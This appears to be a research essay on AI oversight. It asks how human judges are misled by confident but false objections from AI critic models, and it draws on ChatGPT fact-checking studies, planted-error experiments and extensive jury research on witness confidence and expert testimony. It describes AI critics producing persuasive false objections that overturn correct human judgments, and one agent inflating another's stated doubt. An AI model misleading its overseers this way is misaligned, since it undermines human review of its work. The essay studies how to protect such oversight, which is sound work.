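By rough calculation, per 100 claims, the explanations added about 20 correct verdicts where ChatGPT was right and lost about 3 where it was wrong. The loss was small partly because ChatGPT was usually right, and partly because workers without help were close to guessing and had little accuracy to lose. The unaided judge in the invented example gets 86 out of 100 answers right, so persuasive mistakes can overturn many more correct verdicts.

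The workers spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, so they do not seem to have grown suspicious and checked more carefully. Many said they trusted ChatGPT because its explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted sources, or because they knew nothing about the topic. Workers who read Wikipedia passages instead of an explanation did better on the same claims, with 54% accuracy.

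When workers did resist a wrong explanation, they had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. One claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, but then stated that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One worker remarked that the explanation seemed to support the claim. Even someone who knew nothing about Hughes could dismiss this false objection. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would give readers fewer such clues.

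Si and colleagues' figure of 35% combines two kinds of wrong explanation from ChatGPT, false objections to true claims and false reassurance about false ones, so it does not measure the effect of false objections alone. ChatGPT also gave a verdict on every claim, while a critic may stay silent when it finds nothing wrong with an answer. People may read an objection differently if they know the critic raises one only occasionally.

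### Experts and planted errors

Experts who know more about the subject might be harder to mislead. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first scored the videos alone. They then saw scores and reasons from EduPanel, an AI system for assessing such videos, rated how much they agreed with each score, and could revise their own.

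In the instructions, the researchers warned experts that the assistant could be wrong, but did not mention having altered some of its scores by at least two points. The analysis used 26 of these altered scores, 17 too harsh and 9 too generous. An expert counted as catching the error if they rated their agreement with the altered score at 1 or 2 out of 5.

The experts caught 44% of the planted errors. They caught 40% of the harsh ones, which are the closest to false objections, and 51% of the generous ones. They caught larger errors more often, spotting 55% of those off by four points and 29% of those off by two. They also disagreed with 10% of EduPanel's correct scores.

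At these rates, a judge in the invented example would keep 90% of the true objections, discard 40% of the false ones, and make 17.6 errors. That is fewer than the 24 errors of a judge who believes every objection, but more than the 14 of a judge without the critic. The comparison is only an illustration, because EduPanel's correct scores included praise as well as criticism, and doubting a score is different from rejecting an answer.

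An expert could miss an error without being misled by it. The 12 experts gave 312 ratings, one each for every one of the 26 errors, and revised only 21% of them. To measure how often the errors did damage, the team counted the revised ratings that moved towards the planted score and away from the correct one, which gave a misdirection rate of 17%.

Dong and colleagues describe this 17% as a share of the revised ratings, which would mean that about 11 of the 312 ratings, or less than 4%, were changed in the wrong direction. But they compare it with a 16% rate of helpful changes, which they calculated over all ratings of correct scores. If the 17% also covered all ratings, about 53 would have been changed in the wrong direction, which is most of the revisions. Either way, the experts left most of their scores unchanged.

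This stability does not prove that they recognized the errors. They revised 17% of their ratings when EduPanel was right, only slightly fewer than when it was wrong, so they may have been reluctant to change a score they had already given. A judge who reads the critic's objections before forming an opinion has no earlier score to keep. Some ratings might also have changed without AI, but the study had no group that rated the videos twice without it for comparison.

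*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a contrasting result from a trial in a large university course. Teaching assistants used an AI that marked whether students' work met each item on a list of criteria. They found it easy to correct the AI when it wrongly marked an item as missing, but harder to notice when it wrongly marked one as satisfied. The paper therefore suggests that such an AI could be stricter.

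The kind of objection may explain the difference between the two studies. If an AI reports that an essay has no conclusion, a teaching assistant can disprove this by finding the conclusion. If it gives a video's pacing 2 instead of 4, no single passage proves the score wrong. The false objection in the online shop was as easy to check as the claim about the missing conclusion. The difference may also be partly chance, since the EduPanel result is based on few planted errors and the other result comes from what the assistants said about their experience.

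### Four reviewers who shared one critique

In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) tried a new review procedure on one paper that a machine-learning conference had rejected in 2025. The four original reviewers had scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8 on a scale where 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it. In the trial, ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a detailed critique without a score. Four newly recruited researchers read the critique and then scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6.

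The average fell only slightly, from 5.75 to 5.25, but the scores moved much closer together. Three of the four were now below the threshold, up from one. Wang and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the long list of strengths and weaknesses drew everyone towards a borderline score.

The narrower range of scores could have several other explanations. The new reviewers were different people, two of them never opened the paper, and the original reviewers had settled on their scores after hearing the paper's authors respond. With only one paper and four people in each group, it could also be a coincidence. To isolate the effect of the critique, the team would have needed similar reviewers who scored the paper without seeing the critique.

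The trial shows even less about false objections, because nobody established which of ChatGPT's criticisms were true, and the paper has no known correct score. A direct test would insert a criticism known to be false into half of the reviewers' copies of the critique and compare the two groups' scores.

The result illustrates the risk of giving several reviewers the same critic. An editor who receives scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6 may take them for four independent judgments, when a single false objection could have lowered them all.

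The reviewers also had to decide how much each criticism mattered. When the team asked ChatGPT what score its critique implied, it gave an 8, but the people who had read that critique scored the paper 5 or 6. A judge can reach a wrong verdict even when every objection is true, by treating a minor flaw as a serious one.

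## Why confident but wrong testimony is believed

A judge who cannot check an objection has to decide whether the critic seems knowledgeable, and people often base this on how confident a speaker sounds. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) describes the *confidence heuristic*, the habit of assuming that a more confident speaker is more accurate, knowledgeable and credible.

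This habit makes sense if speakers are *calibrated*, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain, it rains nine times out of ten. People who know nothing about meteorology can then safely decide how much to trust each forecast. But a speaker who is wrong can easily sound as sure as one who is right.

Much of the evidence comes from research on eyewitnesses, because a researcher who stages a crime knows which witnesses later pick the right person. In *Mistaken identification*, a review of this research, Cutler and Penrod (1995) describe a study in which students read about a staged theft and estimated the chance that a witness had identified the thief correctly. The students put it at 83% for a witness who was "completely certain" and 28% for one who was "somewhat uncertain". In the experiment that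 staged the theft, witnesses' confidence had been unrelated to their accuracy.

### Mistaken witnesses whom jurors believed

In 1979 Wells, Lindsay and Ferguson staged a crime in front of 127 students, who then tried to pick the culprit from six photographs. The researchers questioned 24 witnesses who had chosen correctly and 18 who had chosen an innocent person. Another 201 students, acting as jurors, decided whether to believe the identifications. When the questions were neutral, 76% of jurors believed the accurate witnesses and 86% believed the mistaken ones. With leading questions, which lawyers typically use in cross-examination, 84% believed the accurate witnesses and 73% believed the mistaken ones.

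Even under leading questions, nearly three in four jurors believed a mistaken witness. Jurors tended to believe confident witnesses (a correlation of 0.53, where 1 is a perfect relationship), but the witnesses' confidence was almost unrelated to whether the jurors' decisions were right (0.05).

More realistic questioning did not help jurors tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. In a later experiment, practising lawyers and advanced law students examined and cross-examined witnesses in a real courtroom. Jurors who watched the recordings convicted 68% of the time when the witness had identified the right person and 70% of the time when the witness had not.

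Confidence can also make jurors overlook other evidence. In 1981, Lindsay, Wells and Rumpel staged thefts under three sets of viewing conditions. Under the best conditions, witnesses saw the thief for longer and without a disguise, and also spoke with the thief. Jurors then watched cross-examinations of witnesses from each group.

| Viewing conditions | Witnesses' identifications that were right | Jurors who believed a confident witness | Jurors who believed an unconfident witness |
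|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 33% | 76% | 47% |
| Moderate | 50% | 76% | 54% |
| Good | 74% | 78% | 76% |

Jurors took the viewing conditions into account when a witness was unsure, but they believed a confident witness who had barely seen the thief about as often as one who had seen the thief well.

Cutler, Penrod and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed 321 students and 129 former jurors a videotaped robbery trial, varying ten details of the testimony. When the witness said she was 100% confident, 67% of jurors convicted, compared with 60% when she said she was 80% confident. Hiding the robber's hair under a cap, waiting 14 days instead of two before the identification, or using a lineup in which few people resembled the robber changed the conviction rate by no more than a percentage point. The jurors had not simply missed these details, since 97% remembered the length of the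 delay.

The seven-point gap is small, but the two versions of the witness also differed little in confidence. *Eyewitness confidence and mock juror decisions of guilt* (Slane and Dodson, 2022) combined 35 studies and also found that confidence had a modest effect on judgments of guilt, of 0.21 to 0.36 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a juror who heard a confident witness would lean further towards guilt than a juror who heard a less confident one about 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% if confidence made no difference.

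Detail can have a similar effect. In experiments that Bell and Loftus published in 1989, jurors read that a prosecution witness had seen a boy buy either "a few store items" or a particular brand of sweets and a particular drink. The detailed version raised the conviction rate from 21% to 33%, and it did so whether or not the details concerned the culprit. But Cutler and Penrod report that memory for minor details does not predict whether a witness identifies the right person.

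### Confidence at the first identification

Other people may make a witness more confident before the trial. In another experiment, Wells, Ferguson and Lindsay told some witnesses what to expect in cross-examination and asked them to prepare. Mistaken witnesses rated their confidence at 6.1 out of 7 if they had been briefed this way and 3.8 if they had not. Jurors believed the briefed ones 73% of the time and the others 44% of the time. Accurate witnesses gained little from the briefing, perhaps because they were already fairly confident.

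Hearing that another witness agrees can also make a witness more confident in a wrong identification. Luus and Wells used biased lineup instructions to get witnesses to identify an innocent person, then told them what a second witness had supposedly done. Confidence averaged 6.9 out of 10 among those who heard nothing, 8.8 among those who heard that the other witness had chosen the same person, and 3.6 among those who heard that the other witness had not seen the culprit in the lineup. It still averaged 8.5 among those who heard that the other witness had chosen the same person and then heard that the witness had withdrawn that choice.

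Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that courts have drawn too broad a lesson from such findings. They agree that a witness's confidence in court is a poor guide to accuracy, but maintain that confidence is informative the first time the witness's memory is tested, if the lineup is fair, the officer does not influence the choice, and the witness states their confidence immediately.

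In one experiment that Wixted and Wells cite, witnesses who made a choice and were 90% to 100% confident were right 85% of the time, while those who were at most 20% confident were right 27% of the time. In their reanalysis of three older experiments, accuracy rose from an average of 61% at the lowest level of confidence to 97% at the highest. Earlier researchers had read the same data as showing a weak relationship, because the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged only 0.37. But a court needs to know how often witnesses with a given level of confidence are right, and a correlation across all witnesses doesn't show that.

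Part of the difference comes from which mistakes count. A police lineup contains one suspect and several "fillers", people whom the police know to be innocent. A witness who picks a filler has made a mistake, but no court will convict the filler. Wixted and Wells therefore count only identifications of the suspect:

$$\text{suspect accuracy} = \frac{\text{identifications of guilty suspects}}{\text{identifications of guilty suspects} + \text{identifications of innocent suspects}}$$

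If half the lineups contain the culprit, witnesses who choose at random would score 50% on this measure. So the 97% is well above chance, but it comes from only three experiments and would fall if fewer lineups contained the culprit.

Ronald Cotton's case shows why it matters when a witness's confidence is assessed. At a 1985 trial, Jennifer Thompson confidently identified him as the man who had raped her, and he spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. But when Thompson first looked at the photographs, she hesitated for nearly five minutes before saying "I think this is the guy". She became increasingly certain after the police told her she had chosen well. Wixted and Wells report that in most cases where DNA evidence cleared someone a witness had misidentified, the witness had initially expressed low confidence.

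Jurors do not seem to distinguish between the confidence a witness expresses at the first identification and at the trial. Slane and Dodson found that both influenced jurors about equally.

People judging testimony may underestimate how much a witness's instructions matter. In an experiment described by Cutler and Penrod, witnesses viewed a lineup that did not contain the culprit. Of those who received biased instructions, 78% picked someone, compared with 33% of those who received unbiased ones. Students who read about the procedure predicted 16% and 18%, respectively. Similarly, a judge who knows only that an AI critic found a flaw may not realise that its instructions required it to name one, as Saunders and colleagues' instructions did.

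### When confidence backfires

In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found that an error damaged witnesses' credibility more if they had been confident about it. Jarrett (2007) describes the two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one, 48 students read a transcript about a campus theft. They found a confident witness more credible than an unsure one when the testimony contained no error, but less credible when it included a time that was an hour and a half too early.

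In the other experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an unsure one. They initially found the confident witness more credible, but favoured the unsure one after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney suggest that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they learn how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports four experiments in which adults and children aged five and six considered a speaker's confidence and accuracy, but only the adults judged speakers less favorably when their confidence did not match their accuracy.

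Discrediting an eyewitness usually makes jurors less likely to convict, though a well-known early experiment found little effect. In that experiment, run by Elizabeth Loftus in 1974, 18% of jurors convicted without an eyewitness and 72% with one. When the defence showed that the witness had very poor eyesight and had not been wearing his glasses, 68% still convicted. Most later studies found a larger drop. When Kennedy and Haygood used the same materials, the conviction rate fell from 72% to 44%, and to 27% when the discredited witness insisted that he was right.

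Exposing errors can also mislead jurors when the errors have little to do with the main claim. Wells and Leippe had a lawyer point out witnesses' mistakes about minor details of a theft. Belief in mistaken witnesses was 71% without this questioning and 58% with it. Belief in accurate witnesses dropped more, from 75% to 38%. An AI critic that correctly reports a serious bug but gets a line number wrong could lose a judge's trust in the same way, and the judge would then approve the faulty code.

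Extreme confidence can reduce credibility even when no error is exposed. In an experiment with 299 American students, actors played a forensic expert testifying that a convicted murderer was likely to be violent again. The students found the expert most credible when he was moderately confident, slightly less credible when he was highly confident, and much less credible when he was nervous and hesitant. But the highly confident expert also spoke loudly and quickly, so the students may have disliked his manner rather than his certainty. Experts' qualifications and the complexity of their evidence also affect jurors.

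### Whether people look at an adviser's record

Sah and colleagues tested whether people use an adviser's track record when they have one. They asked 184 people to estimate strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. After making an estimate, each participant received a fictional adviser's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers told participants that the adviser had seen the person's whole body. Some advisers were about 95% confident and others about 30%. For the first five photographs, half the advisers were always right and half were always wrong. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs.

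With this feedback, people rated the confident but wrong adviser as the least credible. When given later advice, they moved 84% of the way towards the estimates of an adviser who had been right and 54% of the way towards those of one who had been wrong. The adviser's earlier confidence made no clear difference to how far they moved. People still gave some weight to an adviser who had been wrong all five times, perhaps because they believed the adviser had seen more than they had.

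In a second experiment, with 377 people, some participants received feedback free, some received none, and others could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph. The feedback was expensive, because a good estimate could earn at most two tickets.

| Feedback on the adviser | Moved towards a confident adviser | Moved towards an unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% (no significant difference) |
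| None | 93% | 60% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |

People without feedback followed confident advisers more closely, whether or not the advisers were right. Compared with people who got free feedback, they rated confident, accurate advisers as less credible but followed them just as closely. A judge who claims to be cautious about an adviser may therefore still follow the advice.

When feedback was for sale, 53% of people with an unconfident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. The price was the same for both groups, so confidence seems to have made people less willing to check, although the price may explain why many people never bought any. Confidence had a large effect on people who never bought feedback and none on those who did. This comparison is weaker evidence because people chose whether to buy, and the buyers may have been more careful from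 the start.

### Calibrated confidence in AI critics

An AI critic's written objection lacks some of the signs that help people judge a witness. Thompson's five-minute hesitation was a warning, but a critic's comment that an empty order will crash the program may read the same whether the model was nearly certain or guessing. Detail isn't a reliable sign either, because a model can name a line and propose a fix for a bug that doesn't exist.

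A developer can have the critic state its confidence in each objection as the chance that the objection is true. Suppose the invented critic does this when it reviews 100 answers, 20 of them flawed, and raises 16 true objections and 20 false ones.

| Label | True objections | False objections | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | 3 | 80% |
| 19% | 4 | 17 | 19% |

A judge who acts only on the objections labelled 80% accepts 8 flawed answers and rejects 3 good ones, making 11 errors. A judge who works alone makes 14 errors, and one who believes every objection makes 24. If the critic labelled all 36 objections 80%, a judge who followed the same rule would also make 24 errors. The labels would then do harm by giving the judge a reason to believe objections that were usually false.

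Calibrated labels are useful only if they also differ between objections that are likely to be true and those that are not. If the critic labeled every objection 44%, the share that are true overall, its labels would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the judge tell true objections from false ones.

Like precision, calibration depends on the share of answers that are flawed. If that share were 5% instead of 20%, objections labelled 80% likely to be true would be true only 46% of the time, so developers need to test the labels on work with a realistic share of flawed answers.

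How a critic words its confidence may matter less than whether that confidence is accurate. Slane and Dodson found that witnesses' confidence had a similar effect whether they expressed it in words or numbers. If the same is true of critics, replacing "probably" with "70%" will not by itself make judges more careful. But a number is easier to test, because a developer can count how many of the objections labelled 70% turn out to be true.

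When several AI agents work together, one agent could also drop the doubt that an earlier one expressed. Suppose one agent reports a possible bug with 30% confidence and another rewrites the report as a firm warning. The added confidence is justified if the second agent has run the program and seen it crash, but if it has only improved the wording, the judge should still see the 30% figure.

Judges also need to see the critic's past accuracy when they read its objection. Sah and colleagues' results suggest that many people won't make the effort to look it up, especially when the critic sounds sure. A code review tool could state beside a comment that 12 of the critic's last 40 warnings about missing checks were correct. An overall figure could hide this weakness. If the critic had also been right in 54 of 60 warnings about other problems, its overall accuracy would be 66%, even though only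 30% of its warnings about missing checks were correct.

A critic's track record has to count the objections that were true, not the ones people accepted. Otherwise, every false objection that a judge believes will improve the record and make the next objection more persuasive. The record must also cover enough cases, because a critic that has been right 8 times out of 10 could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

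## How jurors judge expert witnesses

Jurors can judge an expert witness by more than how confident the witness seems. Psychologists who study persuasion distinguish two routes to a judgment. Jurors can examine the *content* of the testimony, for example by asking whether the expert's study used a sound method. Or they can rely on *outward cues*, such as credentials, fluency or a likeable manner, which are easier to assess but may have little to do with whether the expert is right.

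People tend to rely on outward cues when they lack the motivation or ability to examine the content. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, assumed that jurors are motivated but sometimes cannot follow the evidence. They showed 54 adults an hour-long video of a civil trial in which a worker blamed his cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs. One scientist testified for the worker and another for the company.

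The researchers varied the language and credentials of the worker's expert. He presented the same findings either in plain language, such as "liver disease", or in technical terms, such as "hepatomegaly". He had either degrees from prestigious universities and 45 published articles on cancer, or degrees from obscure institutions and far fewer articles. The company's expert always used technical language and had impressive credentials. The table shows how many jurors decided for the worker.

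| Credentials of the worker's expert | Technical testimony | Plain testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Impressive | 91% | 64% |
| Modest | 64% | 83% |

The expert was more persuasive with impressive credentials when his testimony was technical. When it was plain, he was more persuasive with weaker credentials, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The verdicts alone are weaker evidence than their percentages make them seem. The first column compares about 11 of 12 jurors with 10 of 16. Calculated from those counts, a gap that large would arise by chance almost one time in five, although Cooper and colleagues report it as highly significant. The difference was clearer in the jurors' estimates of the chance that PCBs had caused the cancer. After technical testimony, these averaged 96% for the distinguished expert and 49% for the other.

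Jurors in every group correctly answered about seven of ten factual questions about the testimony, so they could recall what an expert had said and still rely on credentials to decide whether to believe it. If raters behave similarly, they will rely more on the reputation of the model or the company behind it when a critic describes a simple bug in technical terms.

Credentials and experience are imperfect guides to an expert's accuracy. *Study of Juror Judgments* (Martin and Moore, 2018) describes an experiment by Nicholas Schweitzer in which a forensic scientist's experience influenced jurors more than whether researchers had validated the method. Experience did not seem to affect the verdict, however. *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* cites research showing that experience does not necessarily make experts more accurate.

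Jurors in real trials try to examine the content of expert testimony. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) reviews a study of 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses. The jurors asked experts 257 questions, of which fewer than 6% were about credentials or experience and a third were about causation. Recordings of their deliberations show that they also discussed the substance of the testimony. But jurors who ask sensible questions can still miss a flaw in the answer.

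### Which flaws jurors notice

Margaret Bull Kovera, who reviews 30 years of her research in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, has tested whether judges, lawyers and jurors can recognise flawed research. In one experiment, McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) gave members of the public a sexual harassment case in which an expert described her own study. The expert had shown men sexualised advertisements, then measured how they behaved towards a woman who interviewed them.

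In the sound version, a comparison group of men saw ordinary advertisements. Three other versions each had a flaw:

- **Missing control group:** every man saw the sexualised advertisements, so there was nothing to compare their behaviour with.
- **Confound:** one woman interviewed the men who had seen the sexualised advertisements and another interviewed the rest, so any difference might have been due to the interviewer.
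- **Experimenter bias:** the interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen, and her expectations could have influenced the result.

Jurors rated a study without a control group lower than a sound study. They did not rate studies with a confound or a biased interviewer significantly lower, and none of the three flaws changed their verdicts. Inattention does not seem to explain this. In a later experiment with the same flaws, nearly nine in ten of the people who read about a confound or a biased interviewer could correctly report what the researchers had done, but they apparently did not realise that it mattered.

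An AI critic's evidence can have the same flaws. Suppose a critic reports that a change made a program slower. If the critic timed only the new version, many reviewers would ask how fast the old one was. But they might not object if it timed the old version on a faster computer, or if it expected a slowdown and discarded some of the new version's quicker runs as errors.

Legal training does not seem to solve the problem. Kovera found that judges were about as likely to admit the flawed studies as the sound one. Lawyers who planned how to question the expert rarely mentioned design flaws, and they doubted the sound study as often as the flawed ones.

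People may also recognise good evidence without changing their decision. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) gave people short criminal cases, each with a summary of research suggesting that the suspect might be innocent. These readers considered the research more reliable when it had about 1,000 participants instead of about 10. Readers with doctorates also put more trust in replications and in analyses that combined several studies. Yet readers with and without doctorates did not change their judgments of guilt in response to any of these signs of quality. A developer who asks raters how convincing they found an objection may therefore learn little about how it would affect their decisions.

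### Sensitivity and scepticism

Courts have three standard safeguards against an expert who is wrong. The opposing side can cross-examine the expert or call an expert of its own, and the judge can appoint a neutral one. Any of these can make jurors more *sensitive* to quality, which widens the gap between their trust in sound testimony and in flawed testimony. It can also make them more *sceptical*, so that they trust all expert testimony less. An experiment that uses only flawed testimony cannot distinguish the two effects, because trust falls in both cases.

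The difference matters for AI critics too. The invented critic described earlier finds 80% of flawed answers and objects to 25% of good ones. Suppose a judge believes 90% of its true objections and 60% of its false ones. Under each of two new protocols, the judge believes only 40% of the false objections, but one protocol achieves this by making the judge doubt everything the critic reports.

| Judge | True objections believed | False objections believed | Errors if 20 of 100 answers are flawed | Errors if 50 of 100 are flawed |
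|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old protocol | 90% | 60% | 17.6 | 21.5 |
| More sceptical | 70% | 40% | 16.8 | 27.0 |
| More sensitive | 90% | 40% | 13.6 | 19.0 |

When 20 answers are flawed, most of the critic's objections are false, and the sceptical judge makes slightly fewer errors than before. When 50 are flawed, most of the objections are true, and the same scepticism adds more than five errors. The sensitive judge does better in both cases.

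A developer who claims that a protocol protects judges should show that it leads them to believe fewer false objections without dismissing more true ones. The developer needs to test the protocol with both kinds of objection and report the error rate for each. The total number of errors is not enough, because a protocol that only makes judges more skeptical of every objection can reduce that total when most objections in the test are false.

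### Cross-examination

A cross-examiner has to find a flaw in an expert's testimony before exposing it. This is hard because, as *Scientists as Experts Serving the Court* notes, experts typically know much more about their subject than the lawyer questioning them. Researchers can remove this difficulty by writing the questions themselves.

Even then, the questions may not help. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* summarises a 2019 experiment in which Chorn and Kovera had 192 mock jurors consider a psychologist's testimony about an intelligence test. The researchers varied how reliable the test was and whether the psychologist had known what result to expect. In some versions, she stated the test's reliability under cross-examination and, if she had known what result to expect, admitted that this could have made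 the result invalid. Jurors who heard this were no better at evaluating the test.

Questions about simpler flaws have worked better. Kovera reports that scientifically informed cross-examination helped jurors recognise a missing control group. The Fahs-Beck Fund's *Mock jurors' judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2021) describes a small experiment with 55 students. Cross-examining both experts changed how these mock jurors rated the weaker one, which in turn affected their judgments. Their ratings of the stronger expert did not link cross-examination to their judgments in this way.

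A larger experiment measured trust in a strong and a weak expert separately. In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) had 192 students form 32 juries of six and listen to another case about PCBs and cancer. One expert described a published study with a control group and realistic doses, and the other described an unpublished study with no control group and less realistic doses. All the juries heard lawyers question both experts about their credentials, pay and how often they testified for one side. Half also heard questions that exposed the flaws in the weaker study. Jurors rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6 before and after discussing the case.

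| Cross-examination | Stronger expert, before and after discussion | Weaker expert, before and after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials, pay and method | 4.52, then 5.07 | 4.45, then 3.52 |
| Credentials and pay only | 4.64, then 4.76 | 4.88, then 4.36 |

Jurors who had heard the questions about method initially rated the two experts almost equally. After discussion, they trusted the stronger expert more and the weaker one less, as expected if they had become more sensitive to the difference. The gap in trust was much smaller in the other juries.

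The effect of discussion on verdicts is less clear. Salerno and colleagues combined each juror's verdict and confidence into a 22-point accuracy score, counting a verdict as accurate if it agreed with the stronger study. The average score rose by about 1.2 points during discussion in both conditions. But in a statistical model that also accounted for how much jurors enjoy effortful thinking, discussion appeared to reliably help only the jurors who had heard about the flaws. Among the others, those who least enjoy such thinking seemed to become less accurate.

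Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the accurate verdict. About six ran out of time, so roughly as many agreed on the wrong verdict as on the right one. The jurors did consider the science, since 80% of their comments about the experts concerned the content of the testimony.

Surprisingly, juries that spent a larger share of their comments on outward cues, such as credentials and pay, were slightly more likely to reach the accurate verdict, although this result was only just statistically significant. The benefit came from jurors who already favoured the stronger expert and had heard the weaker study's flaws exposed. Talking about credentials as well as method made them more persuasive to the other jurors. A panel of raters can therefore reach the right verdict partly for irrelevant reasons, and its agreement doesn't show that every member understood the objection.

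Cross-examination can also target how an expert reached a conclusion. In Thompson and Scurich's *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations of Forensic Science Evidence* (2019), jurors at a county courthouse considered a hypothetical case in which the main prosecution witness was a forensic dentist. They found him less credible, and were less likely to convict, when he admitted either that his interpretation was subjective or that he had seen case information that was irrelevant to his task and could have biased him.

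These jurors responded to a kind of bias that Chorn and Kovera's jurors overlooked, perhaps because it is easier to see how knowing about a case could influence a dentist's opinion than how a psychologist's expectations could affect a test score. But the experiment does not show that the questions made verdicts more accurate, because the jurors might have doubted a correct dentist just as much as a mistaken one.

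Thompson and Scurich suggest that forensic scientists can protect themselves from this challenge by not seeing irrelevant information. Developers can do the same with AI critics. If one agent suspects a bug and a second has to confirm it, the second could examine the code without knowing the first one's conclusion.

A general admission that one can be wrong has less predictable effects. In another of Schweitzer's experiments, a forensic expert conceded that the analysis might contain errors. The concession made bite-mark evidence less persuasive but fingerprint analysis more credible. Schweitzer suspected that jurors already had more faith in fingerprints. A standard warning that an AI critic can make mistakes might likewise increase trust in a critic that people already regard highly.

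### Opposing experts

An opposing expert can find flaws that a lawyer would miss and explain why they matter. Levett and Kovera (2008) tested this with a written trial in which a defence expert described either a sound study or a flawed one. Some jurors read no opposing testimony, while others read testimony from a prosecution expert, who discussed the defence expert's method in only some versions.

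Jurors who read any opposing testimony convicted more often, whether or not the prosecution expert had discussed the method and whether or not the defence expert's study was sound. The jurors had become more sceptical of expert evidence in general, so the defendant lost the benefit of good evidence as well as bad. Hans notes that they did recognise a difference in quality between the studies, but the opposing expert did not make them better at recognising it.

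Kovera argues that the disagreement led jurors to question whether scientists generally accepted the research, and so to doubt both experts. If people react to AI critics the same way, a second AI that disputes an objection could lead a judge to ignore both AIs, even when the objection is true.

How the opposing expert presents the criticism may matter. Kovera describes a later experiment in which opposing testimony did help jurors assess the evidence. The expert used a visual demonstration to show how each flaw in the other study undermined its conclusions, so jurors could follow the reasoning themselves instead of choosing which expert to trust.

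Opposing experts have also reduced the influence of forensic evidence. In a 2021 experiment that Hans describes, Mitchell and Garrett found that a defence expert could neutralise the prosecution's fingerprint evidence by testifying either that the print was too poor for a definite conclusion or that it excluded the defendant. Testimony about the method and its substantial error rates worked less well. In an experiment published in 2024, however, an expert reduced the impact of a prosecution expert by explaining the limitations that research has found in firearms examination.

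An opposing expert who could persuade jurors to disregard any fingerprint match would protect innocent defendants who were wrongly matched, but would also help guilty ones. To show that such testimony helps jurors tell correct matches from mistaken ones, researchers would need to test it with both kinds.

### Court-appointed experts and experts who testify together

When each side chooses its own experts, jurors may hear an unrepresentative opinion. A party that dislikes one expert's conclusion can hire another, and *Scientists as Experts Serving the Court* points out that the jury usually doesn't learn about the first. A developer could create the same problem by running a critic ten times and showing the judge only the one review that found a fault. The judge would need to know about the other nine reviews to interpret that one.

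A court-appointed expert has no side to support, but jurors might trust a neutral expert too much. Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991) tested the effect of neutrality in *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*. They showed a re-enacted rape trial to 686 registered voters, 540 of whom deliberated in juries. They varied whether the expert testified for a party or as a neutral witness, whether the testimony was one-sided or balanced, and whether it was about a lie-detector test or the psychological effects of rape.

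A neutral expert might persuade jurors either through the official role or by presenting both sides, so it is useful that the experiment varied balance separately from neutrality. Because it did not vary whether the expert was right, it could show how much influence neutrality gives an expert, but not whether jurors resist a neutral expert who is wrong. A developer could test this for AI critics by attributing the same true and false objections either to a "neutral reviewer" or to a critic told to find fault.

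Courts could also change when experts testify. In an ordinary trial, opposing experts may appear days or weeks apart. Shari Seidman Diamond, who studied the Arizona juries, suggests that back-to-back testimony would make the experts easier to compare. Hans presents this as a promising reform but cites no experiment that tested it. This order might help jurors see where the experts disagree, or it might make the conflict more obvious and increase scepticism.

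The evidence for simple aids is better. In an experiment by Hans and colleagues on DNA evidence, jurors watched a one-hour trial in which two experts disagreed. Those given a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary, or a checklist to guide their decision, understood the evidence better. Taking notes and asking questions made no difference in this short trial, although they have often helped in other studies. Raters could use a checklist to record which input triggers the reported bug and whether anyone has run the code with that input.

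### Limits of mock juries

Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison because of their verdict. *Juror Characteristics and Decision Making in a Developed Coercive Control Case* warns that this may make them more willing to convict. Many experiments also use students, short written cases or jurors who decide alone. Cooper and colleagues' mock trial had no cross-examination, and their jurors did not deliberate.

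Evidence from real trials is more reassuring. Hans reports that in one large study, judges said they would have reached the same verdict as the jury in 78% of criminal cases, and that studies have found similar rates of agreement in simple and complex trials. But judges also struggle to recognise flawed research, so a judge and jury could agree and both be wrong.

Richard Lempert examined 13 complex trials in detail and considered the verdict hard to defend in only two. He attributed those two verdicts mainly to the lawyers and the courts. In an asbestos case, the plaintiffs' expert testified that the disease gets worse over time. The defence called nobody to explain that the course of the disease varies, and the jury awarded damages as if every plaintiff would become as ill as the sickest one.

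Even good jury research leaves out how trust in an AI critic might change with experience, because a juror usually hears an expert once and never finds out whether the expert was right. A programmer may read hundreds of comments from the same critic and later discover that some were false. Programmers might then learn which objections to distrust, or start to dismiss them all.

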